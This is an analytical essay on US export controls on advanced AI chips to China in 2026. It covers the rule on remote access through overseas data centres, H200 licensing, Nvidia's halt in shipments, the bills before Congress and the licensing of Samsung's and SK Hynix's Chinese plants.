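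BIS treated the guidance as a reminder of existing law, and it had some good evidence for that view. Its January 2026 rule kept a presumption of denial for sales to Chinese-owned companies abroad, which would have made little sense if those sales needed no licence. In November, BIS again described this licence requirement as already in force.

BIS therefore has the stronger case on what the regulations required, at least from January 2026, but its critics are more persuasive on enforcement. If everyone had already understood the requirement, the department would have had less need to announce that it would enforce it. NTD reported that it was unclear how many chips sellers had exported during the year in question, so nobody can say how much the licensed totals understate what Chinese companies bought.

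The guidance applied only to future sales and transfers. It did not require data centres to stop using chips they already had, or suppliers to stop servicing the servers. Chinese companies could still rent the same chips from non-Chinese owners.

### Why rented chips needed no licence

Someone who rents computing power sends data and instructions to a distant computer and gets results back, while the chips stay where they are. In 2009 BIS concluded in an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity in this way was not subject to the EAR, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

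Renting allowed Chinese companies to avoid both the volume and the performance limits on direct sales. A company licensed to buy 75,000 H200s could rent another 75,000 in Singapore, and BIS would not have counted them toward its limit. It could also rent Blackwell chips, which the administration had refused to let Nvidia sell to China.

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company whose advanced chips Chinese firms used remotely, drew the most attention. US officials were also investigating whether it had diverted restricted chips to China. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cited reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, five times the $2.4 billion Nvidia earned from licensed sales in China in the quarter to October. The comparison is rough, because the deals may have covered several years and some of the chips may have served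 other customers, but it suggests that one foreign data-centre company could have provided Chinese users with more computing power than all of Nvidia's licensed H200 deliveries.

Megaspeed also explains much of the timing of the rule on overseas data centres. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November after acknowledging an affair with a former Megaspeed executive. BIS released the rule four days later, but work on it had begun before the resignation, and lawyers had been expecting it for some time.

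### Who needs a licence under the November rule

The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if the exporter has "knowledge" that the data centre will give a company from China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country access to a significant volume of computing power. A company counts as being from one of these countries if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters there, so a Chinese company cannot avoid the requirement by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore.

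Under the EAR, a seller who is aware that something is highly probable counts as knowing it, and cannot escape responsibility by deliberately avoiding the facts. BIS also requires exporters and data centres to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners. The licence requirement covers indirect access, so a data centre that rents chips to a reseller needs to consider who the reseller's customers are.

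BIS reviews these applications case by case, but sales to Chinese-owned data centres abroad still face a presumption of denial. BIS would therefore be more likely to approve Alibaba's use of H200s in Malaysia if a Malaysian company owned the chips and rented them out. One possible justification for the difference is that an independent owner can cut off a customer that breaks the conditions.

The requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users. BIS reasoned that these systems do not pose the same security threat. The exemption could benefit Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, which all run large shopping or social media services. It may be hard to enforce, because a company can use the same chips to recommend videos during the day and train a language model at night.

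### A threshold of 12 million TPP

A licence is required when the computing power available to these customers exceeds 12 million TPP. For H200s, that means:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,920 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 60,000 | 201 |

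The threshold is low compared with the direct sales that BIS licensed, at about 1% of the 75,000 H200s that it allowed several Chinese companies to buy. Nvidia sells GB300s in racks of 72, so a data centre would exceed the threshold by giving Chinese customers three racks.

The rule would not prevent a Chinese company from renting enough computing power to train a model like DeepSeek's V3, though the largest models of 2026 need far more. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reported that it trained V3, released in December 2024, with about 2.8 million hours of computing on H800 chips, which have the same TPP as the H200. The same training would take about five months on 757 H200s, just below the threshold.

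The limit applies to a single data centre or to a group of "linked data centers", meaning facilities connected so that they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator therefore cannot avoid the limit by dividing a large cluster among neighbouring buildings. Morrison Foerster advised companies with several sites to check whether BIS might count those sites together, and to consider separating the chips that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

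Ten unconnected data centres could each offer Chinese customers 757 H200s, or 7,570 in total, without any of them crossing the threshold. Training one model across unconnected sites would be difficult, but a company could easily run copies of a finished model in all ten. The threshold therefore restricts large training runs more effectively than the everyday use of trained models.

TPP measures speed rather than hours of use, so the limit also does not reflect the total computing a customer buys. Renting 700 H200s for a year provides far more computing than renting 1,000 for a week, but only the shorter rental exceeds 12 million TPP.

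### Five countries with their own requirement

BIS separately began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the customers are. It said these countries presented a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

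According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), sales to companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from this country requirement, subject to monthly reports. These sales are still subject to the rule on Chinese customers, so a US cloud company in Malaysia can receive chips without a licence only if it stays below the threshold for Chinese firms or uses the chips for something the rule exempts.

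The table shows how the two requirements combine for H200s.

| Destination of the chips | Before 19 November 2026 | From 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese company's data centre in China | Licence required | Licence required |
| Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia | Licence required, according to BIS | Licence required |
| Malaysian company's data centre in Malaysia, with no Chinese customers | No licence | Licence required because of the country |
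| US company's data centre in Malaysia, renting 2,000 H200s to a Chinese AI developer | No licence | Licence required because of the customer |
| US company's data centre in Malaysia, renting 500 H200s to a Chinese AI developer | No licence | No licence, but monthly reports required |
| Japanese company's data centre in Japan, renting 500 H200s to a Chinese AI developer | No licence | No licence |

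The rule does not cover data centres in the United States, because delivering a chip to one is not an export. A Chinese company could still rent computing power there without needing a licence under this rule.

BIS did not replace the AI Diffusion Rule's allotments with quotas for any of the five countries, so the volume of sales will depend on how it decides individual applications.

BIS also threatened action against governments that tolerate evasion. It could recommend import restrictions, impose new licence requirements or lower a country's status under US export controls. Malaysia or Singapore could therefore lose more than chip sales if its authorities ignored front companies.

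### Chips already in data centres

BIS normally loses most of its control over a chip once the buyer has it. The November rule restores some of that control through a broad definition of a transfer. Under the EAR, changing how an item is used within a foreign country can count as a transfer, even if the item never moves.

Suppose a Thai company bought 5,000 H200s in 2025 to serve local banks. Renting 2,000 of them to a Chinese AI developer would now be a change of use that requires a licence. The data centre's owner or operator must apply, even if it bought the chips second-hand and never dealt with the original exporter. The requirement also applies to covered US-origin chips built into servers made elsewhere. The EAR normally allow a foreign product to contain a small share of controlled US parts, but according to Morrison Foerster, companies cannot use this allowance here.

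A data centre that was already serving Chinese customers above the threshold before 19 November must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, to continue doing so. But exporters making new sales have needed licences since the rule took effect. BIS also included a 30-day allowance for certain shipments already on their way.

BIS says that if the data centre misses the deadline, it may "face future export restrictions". This is weaker than an order to switch off the chips or disconnect the customers. The threat would give a company planning to buy thousands of new processors a strong reason to comply. It would matter less to one that already had all the processors it needed, although that company might still need American software updates and spare parts.

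BIS may have chosen this sanction because an existing service involves no new export and no change of use. BIS had also told data-centre companies in its old advisory opinions that providing remote computing was not subject to the EAR. Morrison Foerster called some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier services significant but contestable. A data centre that relied on BIS's published position would have a reasonable defence if the government later accused it of having always broken the rules.

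The deadline also creates a practical problem for BIS, because data centres in many countries may apply at once. Under the normal timetable, an application takes about 39 days even if BIS has no questions and no department objects, so a data centre would have had to apply by about 9 January to get a decision by 17 February.

### Treasury, the White House and Commerce

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy. (The administration had ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".) Stan quoted a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who said they had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write.

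The Treasury, which has no regular role in reviewing chip licences, became involved after a public dispute over whether the Commerce Department was acting too slowly. Axios reported in November that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had stalled restrictions the president had already approved, which the department denied. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he was frustrated by Commerce's delay in restricting exports to Megaspeed (Associated Press, *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports*, ABC News, 2026).

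Shortly before the rule's release, two people familiar with the process said the Commerce Department was finalising it, according to The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*. This does not contradict the BIS statement, since one department can draft a rule and another can prepare it for publication. But the report makes it harder to tell who was responsible for the delay.

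Bessent's criticism and BIS's statement both support the claim that officials outside Commerce forced the decision, but they do not establish that Lutnick defied the president. Commerce could have delayed the rule because Lutnick opposed it, or because it was trying to settle definitions and anticipate legal challenges. The rule runs to 132 pages and affects data centres around the world, so some delay would have been normal. Bessent also had an interest in presenting his own department as the one that acted.

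Commerce still controls most of the next steps. BIS will receive the licence applications, and the Secretary of Commerce can decide which countries to add to the group of five, under a provision that does not mention the Treasury. If Lutnick's department was reluctant to restrict these exports, it could still approve many case by case, subject to objections from the other reviewing departments.

### Nvidia stops shipping

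Nvidia disclosed the halt in H200 shipments on an earnings call on 17 November. Colette Kress, who had become interim chief executive after Huang's resignation, said the company's forecast included no licensed sales of Hopper chips, as reported in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). On 20 November a spokesperson confirmed to the Associated Press that shipments had stopped despite the approvals.

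The forecast alone would have been weak evidence of a lasting halt, because Nvidia had also left Chinese sales out of its August forecast and those sales still went ahead. The statement that Nvidia was no longer shipping is much stronger evidence, but it does not rule out a return to the market.

Nvidia's quoted statements do not explain the decision. The November rule is an unlikely cause, since it deals with data centres outside China and leaves case-by-case review in place for direct H200 sales. Three other explanations fit the circumstances:

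- Chinese restrictions: Beijing had been holding back approvals, and H200s were piling up in Hong Kong. Nvidia had little reason to send more chips to customers who could not use them.
- Political pressure: Huang had just resigned, officials were investigating Megaspeed, and Congress was preparing to publish the licence records. Further sales to China could have brought the company more scrutiny even if they were legal.
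- Production: Nvidia had reportedly stopped making H200s in March, though it probably still had several hundred thousand in stock.

The Chinese restrictions are the best-supported explanation, because they had already held down sales for months. But they do not fully explain why Nvidia's small shipments stopped altogether. Harvey Jones, Nvidia's newly appointed board chair, said "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace". He may have been referring to Chinese policy, American policy or both.

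At $27,000 each, the roughly 491,000 H200s that Nvidia had licences for but had not shipped would bring in:

491,000 × $27,000 ≈ $13.3 billion

That is more than a tenth of Nvidia's total revenue for the quarter to October, although the company could have spread the sales over several years. Licences issued in early 2026 could remain valid until 2030, so Nvidia can wait. It could resume sales without a new decision from BIS while its licences were in force.

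### Do the licences still stand?

The public evidence up to 20 November suggests that the earlier approvals remained in force. On that day, Nvidia described its shipments as "legal and authorized" and said they had stopped despite those approvals. A BIS spokesperson told the Associated Press that the department still based its approach to H200 licensing on the January rule. Neither said that any licences had been suspended or revoked.

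This evidence is not conclusive, because BIS could have withdrawn a licence without announcing it. When Intel lost its licence to sell to Huawei in 2024, outsiders learned of it partly because Intel warned investors that its revenue would fall. Nvidia had already removed licensed Hopper sales from its forecast, so it would not have to lower that forecast again if it lost the licences.

AMD told the Associated Press that it complied with US export controls and maintained "rigorous processes", but did not say whether it was shipping MI325Xs to China. If AMD had shipped none of its 300,000 licensed chips, the two companies together would have had about 791,000 left to deliver.

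Bessent did not ask for those approvals to be withdrawn. In a CNBC interview on 20 November, he said "The proper chip restrictions are in place" and that older Nvidia chips needed no further limits. Although his Treasury Department had helped to direct the November rule, he was content for Nvidia to keep selling H200s to China under licence. He objected to Chinese companies using foreign data centres to reach newer chips.

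Some members of Congress described the policy more broadly. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the November rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) and said America's most advanced AI chips were "simply not for sale" to China. That was accurate for Blackwell and Rubin chips, but the rule did not stop sales of the H200, an older chip powerful enough that BIS had presumed denial of licences for it until January.

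### Two bills in Congress

The AI Overwatch Act would require the administration to notify Congress of a proposed licence for powerful chips for China and wait 30 days before BIS could issue it. Congress could block the licence during that time by passing a joint resolution. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2 on 21 January 2026.

The president can veto a joint resolution, so Congress would usually need a two-thirds majority in both houses to stop a sale the president wanted. Congress has a similar power over arms sales and rarely manages to block one. The bill would probably have more effect by delaying sales and informing Congress about them. Under the bill, members would have learned about the order for 75,000 H200s for Tencent before BIS approved it, instead of months later.

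As introduced, the bill would also revoke existing licences for the chips it covers. That would block the remaining H200 and MI325X sales even if BIS wanted them to continue. The bill had not become law by 20 November, and BIS was still relying on its January rule.

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require advanced chips to have location verification before they are exported. Companies with export licences would also have to tell BIS if they received credible information that someone had moved a chip to an unapproved place, passed it to another user or tampered with it.

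This would not change the number of chips on each licence, but it could still reduce sales. Nvidia might have to update its stock of H200s before shipping them. Chinese buyers might also refuse chips that report their location, because China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia in 2025 about tracking in the H20.

Location checks would help BIS find a chip smuggled from Singapore to China, but they would not reveal that a Chinese company was remotely using a chip in a Singapore data centre. BIS would still need information about the data centre's customers to detect that.

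If either bill has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Morrison Foerster noted predictions of intense congressional oversight of the administration's chip policy. Congress can exercise that oversight without a new law, as the House Foreign Affairs Committee did when it released the licence records.

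## How licensed sales differ from unrestricted sales

Nvidia has sold AI chips to China both with and without licences. Until April 2025 it could sell any number of H20s to an ordinary Chinese company without asking BIS, and in 2026 it sold H200s under licence. Even when the chip itself doesn't require a licence, sellers need permission to supply military users and companies on the Entity List. The table gives the other legal differences.

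| Point | No licence requirement | Licensed sale |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Seller and buyer agree on it | BIS sets a maximum |
| Buyers | Any company that no separate restriction covers | Companies named on an approved application |
| Conditions on use | General bans, such as those on military uses | General bans plus the terms of the licence |
| What the US government learns | Little before the sale | Names, quantities, prices and intended uses |
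| Stopping sales | BIS imposes a licence requirement | BIS revokes licences or stops granting them |
| What a buyer can expect | Supply until the rules change | Supply up to the maximum, unless BIS revokes the licence |

### Volume and buyers

From May 2026, the US limit on volume had little practical effect in mainland China, because Beijing was admitting far fewer H200s than BIS had licensed. US licensing made a real difference to sales for use abroad, which accounted for most early requests for H200s and which Chinese customs officers could not block. Without a licence requirement, Alibaba could have bought H200s for its own data centres in Malaysia, although Beijing might still have pressed it not to.

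BIS also restricted who could buy. Any unlisted civilian company could order H20s in early 2025, whereas the 21 licences issued by May 2026 covered a limited group of approved buyers. A Chinese start-up outside that group had to find a seller willing to apply for a licence on its behalf, or rent computing power from a company that already had chips.

### Conditions and information

The regulations set very different conditions on use for licensed and unrestricted sales, but the conditions are hard to enforce. A company buying H20s before April 2025 did not have to list its remote users or accept inspections, but H200 buyers later did. Matt Pottinger, the former deputy national security adviser, said in January 2026 that the ban on military use would be "very, very difficult, if not impossible, to enforce", according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s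 H200*. Democratic congressman Jim Costa said the ban "rings hollow" because Beijing has a strategy of breaking down barriers between its commercial and military sectors. Both spoke before Nvidia had delivered any H200s, and BIS has published no inspection results that would test their predictions.

Licence conditions also bind only the buyers who go through BIS. Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*, report that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China. He said the company had complied with export controls. Lewis cites an expert estimate that smugglers brought in about 140,000 advanced chips in 2024, worth $5–7 billion. That is more than the roughly 89,000 H200s Nvidia sold in China under licence in the quarter to October 2026.

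The government learns much more from licensed sales than from unrestricted ones. US export filings cover goods leaving the United States, so an unrestricted H20 shipped from Taiwan would generally not have appeared in them. For an H200, BIS received the names of the buyer and intended users, the quantity and the price. The quality of this information is less certain, since every application from Nvidia and AMD gave the same "low" rating for diversion risk. But the applications named Maginfra and New Matrix, so Congress and journalists could check who those companies were, whereas an unrestricted sale would have given them much less to check.

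### Reversal and planning

In practice, BIS can stop unrestricted sales almost as quickly as licensed ones. It can revoke a licence without notice, and in April 2025 it stopped unrestricted sales of the H20 at once by writing to Nvidia. The practical advantage of licensing is that it lets BIS treat buyers separately, withdrawing one company's licence or leaving an application undecided without restricting the whole trade.

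Chinese companies could not safely plan years ahead, whether or not their purchases needed a licence. H20 buyers had needed no licence, yet they lost their supply overnight. H200 buyers had a known maximum but no guaranteed minimum, and their licences depended on US politics. On 12 November 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson said consensus was growing in Congress on limiting chip exports to China, according to CNA's *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026).

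This uncertainty matters less for AI chips, which a company can install within months, than for factories that take years to build and equip.

### Samsung and SK Hynix: from standing permission to annual approval

South Korea's two large memory chip makers, Samsung and SK Hynix, have plants in China that depend on US chipmaking tools. Between 2025 and 2026, the two companies went from nearly unrestricted trade in these tools to annual licensing. This makes them a useful comparison, although the US permissions for their plants cover tools rather than AI chips.

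Until the end of 2025 the plants had "validated end-user" status, under a programme that BIS created in 2007 and later adapted for data centres in its AI Diffusion Rule. A committee from the Departments of State, Defense, Energy and Commerce approves a company, its sites and the items it may receive. Suppliers can then send those items without a licence for each shipment. SiliconANGLE's *Samsung, SK Hynix receive US approval to ship American chipmaking gear* (2025) explains that the status became important to Samsung and SK Hynix after the United States restricted exports of chipmaking tools to China in 2022.

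On 2 September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025), which revoked the authorizations of Samsung, SK Hynix and Intel's former plant in Dalian, which SK Hynix had bought. In the rule, BIS gave no reason and did not accuse any of the companies of a violation. The revocation took effect 120 days later, on 31 December, although BIS had no legal duty to wait. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC lost the same status for its plant in Nanjing, according to Fortune (2025).

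BIS expected the change to bring in 1,000 more licence applications a year. Outlook Business' *US Revokes Export Exemptions for Samsung & SK Hynix* reports that BIS would approve licences to maintain existing plants, but not to upgrade or expand them.

On 30 December, the day before the old status expired, sources told Reuters that Washington had granted Samsung and SK Hynix an annual licence for 2026, according to The Standard's *US approves Samsung SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026*. This presumably spared BIS and the companies many of the 1,000 expected applications.

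| Period | Permission | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Until 31 December 2025 | Standing authorisation for approved items and sites | Until BIS withdrew it |
| 2026 | Annual licence | One calendar year |
| From 2027 | New approval needed each year | One year at a time |

The new system soon affected investment. SK Hynix wanted to install more US tools at its Dalian plant, which makes NAND flash, the memory in phones and solid-state drives. It planned to use the extra income to help its US subsidiary, Solidigm, build two plants in New York for about $45 billion.

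Executives from SK Hynix's subsidiary Solidigm met Commerce officials nearly ten times between late August and early November 2026, according to TechSpot's *US export restrictions on China threaten SK Hynix's plans*. The two sides disagreed about what counted as expansion. SK Hynix argued that putting tools into an empty cleanroom (a dust-free production hall) it had built in 2023 would not add capacity. This is hard to accept, since the company wanted the tools to produce more. BIS neither approved nor formally denied the licence. The Treasury would also have had to waive its restrictions on US investment in China.

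By 4 December BIS had still not granted the licences, and Solidigm had dropped its New York plans, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory, sources say* (2026). Besides the licensing delay, a slowdown in the NAND market contributed to that decision, one source said. In early November, less than two months before its 2026 licence was due to expire, the company was still negotiating a separate licence for equipment to maintain the Dalian plant in 2027.

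Under the standing authorisation, SK Hynix could have ordered any eligible tool for Dalian without a new decision from BIS. Officials could use annual approval to stop the company from installing tools in a building that already existed. Even the standing authorisation was less secure than free trade, because BIS could end it by issuing a short rule, without finding any wrongdoing.

### The positions on licensed sales

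Supporters of the H200 sales say the United States can earn money from an older chip while withholding its best ones. Some Republicans argued in January 2026 that the sales would help control China's AI ambitions by making the country reliant on a powerful but second-tier American product, Nextgov reported. Their support depended on enforcement. Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman who welcomed the rule, said regulations "are only as good as your willingness to enforce them". Licensing also lets BIS stop sales later, if it remains willing to enforce the rules.

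EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) reports that Huang defends licensed access to China as a way to preserve US influence and warns that restrictions could help Huawei build a protected market. He argues that a Chinese company that cannot depend on American chips has more reason to buy from Huawei, whose products then improve with the extra business.

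Critics object to both the vetting and the volume of sales. Chris McGuire, the former US official, said the share of approvals going to alleged Chinese military companies raised doubts about whether Commerce had conducted "any serious national security review", according to Inquisitr. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in January that he was "skeptical that the administration will pick the right customers from the start". After the committee released the licence records in November, he said the administration's approach had put US national security and technological edge at risk.

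Others oppose such sales altogether. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, says the United States should not sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them. At the December hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of "boosting the profits of his company" at the expense of national security, and Republican committee chairman Tim Scott said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Both sides have commercial interests, since Nvidia sells the chips and Anthropic competes with Chinese AI developers.

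Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, noted that BIS had approved about one in four of the requested chips and said it did not seem to be "approving everything they got willy nilly". He also called H200 shipments to China "a rounding error" compared with the size of the market. This weakens the revenue argument for the sales, at least for Nvidia.

### What one approval in four proves

The approval rate depends on how much companies ask for. BIS approved 17% of the H200s that Nvidia asked to sell to Tencent. If Nvidia had applied for only the 75,000 that BIS allowed, the approval rate would have been 100% and Tencent could have bought the same number. A seller who expects BIS to cut the order has a reason to request more, although needing a purchase order makes this harder than it was for Huawei's suppliers.

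Such approval rates can be misleading, as the Huawei licences show. BIS approved about 70% of applications to supply Huawei, under a stricter policy than the one it later applied to the H200 and MI325X. Huawei's suppliers had chosen their applications cautiously, whereas Nvidia and AMD asked for far more than BIS would grant. The two rates are also not strictly comparable, because the Huawei rate counts applications and the H200 and MI325X rate counts chips.

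The nine AI chip licences for exactly 75,000 chips together account for:

9 × 75,000 = 675,000 chips

That is about 77% of all the chips BIS approved. Rasgon was right that BIS did not approve everything, but most of the approved volume seems to reflect a standard ceiling rather than a judgement about how many chips each buyer could safely have. A list of the buyers BIS rejected, and why, would be much better evidence that it screened them.

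The critics' evidence has a similar weakness. The military companies' share of approvals does not prove that officials failed to review them, because the officials may have known the risk and accepted it. If BIS accepted companies with empty offices as parties to the sales, that is stronger evidence that officials failed to review the companies.

### Leverage after delivery

A licence gives the United States leverage only over chips that a buyer still expects to receive. Lewis goes slightly too far in arguing that it has no real means of preventing a Chinese buyer from turning delivered chips to military use, since BIS can refuse future licences, put the buyer on the Entity List or prosecute an exporter that helped. However, none of these measures disables an H200 that has already been delivered.

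BIS had more leverage over the chips Nvidia had not yet delivered, but Beijing's import policy reduced it. Nvidia had licences for about 491,000 more H200s at the end of October. At the previous quarter's rate of 89,000, delivery would have taken:

491,000 ÷ 89,000 ≈ 5.5 quarters

If BIS had revoked every licence then, China would have lost about 89,000 chips in the following quarter, or more if Beijing would have allowed more imports. After Nvidia stopped shipping in November, revoking the licences could only have removed the chance of sales resuming.

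US trade policy can also weaken the threat to revoke licences. Democrats complained in January that the administration was using H200 sales to bargain in trade talks with China. If officials have offered the chips as part of a wider deal, revoking the licences could upset it, so a buyer may doubt that BIS would revoke them over a breach of conditions.

The United States has more lasting leverage over chipmaking tools than over AI chips, because factories need a steady supply of parts and maintenance. SK Hynix needed a new licence just to maintain equipment it already had at Dalian. An AI data centre also needs repairs and software updates, but its H200s can run for years without another delivery from Nvidia.

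Even with this stronger leverage, the administration did not get everything it wanted. It was pressing SK Hynix to expand manufacturing in the United States, but Solidigm had made the New York project conditional on the tool licences. New York lost the factories when BIS kept its limit on Chinese production.

### Whether the threat of revocation encourages stockpiling

How early a buyer should order when it fears revocation depends on the cost of holding spare chips, since an H200 loses value as faster models come out. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company will need a chip in a year's time. If it buys now, the chip loses $8,000 of its value while it sits unused. If it waits and BIS revokes the licence, getting the same computing power elsewhere will cost it an extra $20,000. It should buy now if the chance of revocation is greater than:

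$8,000 ÷ $20,000 = 40%

If storage and lost value came to only $2,000, a 10% chance would be enough.

In *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades*, Wang (2026) reported in August that Samsung and SK Hynix were increasing spending on equipment for their Chinese NAND plants through 2027, even as their future access to Western tools became less predictable. This is some evidence that they were buying early, while they still could, but NAND prices had been rising since late 2025, which also gave them a business reason to invest. Wang describes the spending as upgrades to existing production lines, which BIS had said it would not license. The companies may have been using tools they already had or buying from other countries, or BIS may have treated some improvements as maintenance.

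The 120 days' notice in 2025 let suppliers keep sending approved tools to the plants without individual licences until the end of the year. BIS gave Nvidia no such period for the H20. Notice makes a change less disruptive for companies but gives them time to build up stock.

Unrestricted sales can lead to more stockpiling than licensed ones if buyers expect a ban. An H20 customer in early 2025 could order as many chips as it could afford. An H200 customer with a licence for 75,000 chips could order them sooner but needed a new licence to buy more. The H200 requests may have been very large partly because companies feared that approvals would end and so asked for several years' supply at once. However, the small batches Beijing allowed kept most buyers from building up much stock.

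### Chinese chips and the argument about dependence

An extra H200 would mainly add to China's total computing power if Chinese chipmakers could not meet domestic demand, and mainly replace a Chinese chip if they could. Evidence from 2026 suggests a shortage. Nvidia and AMD applied to sell 3.44 million chips to Chinese companies, while CNAS expected Chinese factories to make the equivalent of 390,000 H200s that year. Even if real demand was only a quarter of the number in the applications, it was more than twice the expected Chinese output.

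This output figure is a forecast from early in the year, and actual production may have been higher. Demand also showed signs of weakening late in the year. The Korea Times cites the research firm TrendForce as saying that Chinese cloud companies had substantially cut their NAND flash orders. This is only indirect evidence about demand for AI chips, because a company may cut storage orders when it already has enough drives or cannot get the processors to go with them.

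Chinese chips were also less powerful. Lewis estimated that Huawei's best available chip, the Ascend 910C, had 60% of the H100's performance. A buyer would need about 17 910Cs to match the nominal processing power of ten H200s. Huawei planned to release the Ascend 960, with specifications close to the H200's, at the end of 2027.

These figures weaken Huang's argument in the short term. While Huawei can sell every chip it makes, blocking an H200 leaves a Chinese developer with less computing power and does not give Huawei an extra sale that year. The critics are therefore right that volume matters, even at the level Nvidia reached. If Chinese output was spread evenly over the year, it came to about 97,500 H200 equivalents a quarter, so the 89,000 H200s Nvidia sold in the quarter to October added about 90% to China's new supply. Some of those chips were still in Hong Kong, so the increase in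 usable computing power was smaller.

Huang's argument is stronger over a longer period. Reliable customers would help Huawei finance new production, and developers who write software for its chips would find it easier to keep using them. Steady access to Nvidia chips could slow that process. But Beijing was already reserving much of the market for Chinese suppliers, and more US licences cannot remove that protection.

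Supporters who want China to depend on American chips face the same obstacle, even though Chinese companies still relied heavily on Nvidia to train new models in 2026. The H200 will also be less attractive if Huawei releases the Ascend 960 on time.

### A quota larger than demand

Licensed sales can be lower than sales under free trade even when buyers want fewer chips than the licence allows, because the terms of the sale affect demand. If a Chinese buyer bears the full 25% tariff on a $27,000 H200, the price rises to $33,750. If buyers would take 100,000 chips at the lower price but only 85,000 at the higher one, the tariff would reduce sales by 15,000, even under a licence for 500,000.

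Even a large quota can limit sales if demand suddenly rises. If Beijing had lifted all its restrictions at the end of October 2026, Nvidia could have shipped up to 491,000 more H200s under its known licences. It probably had only about 400,000 in stock, so the overall quota would not have limited sales until Nvidia made more. The ceilings for individual buyers would have limited sales sooner. ByteDance, for example, had received about 10,000 H200s by August and could have bought only about 65,000 more from Nvidia without a new licence.
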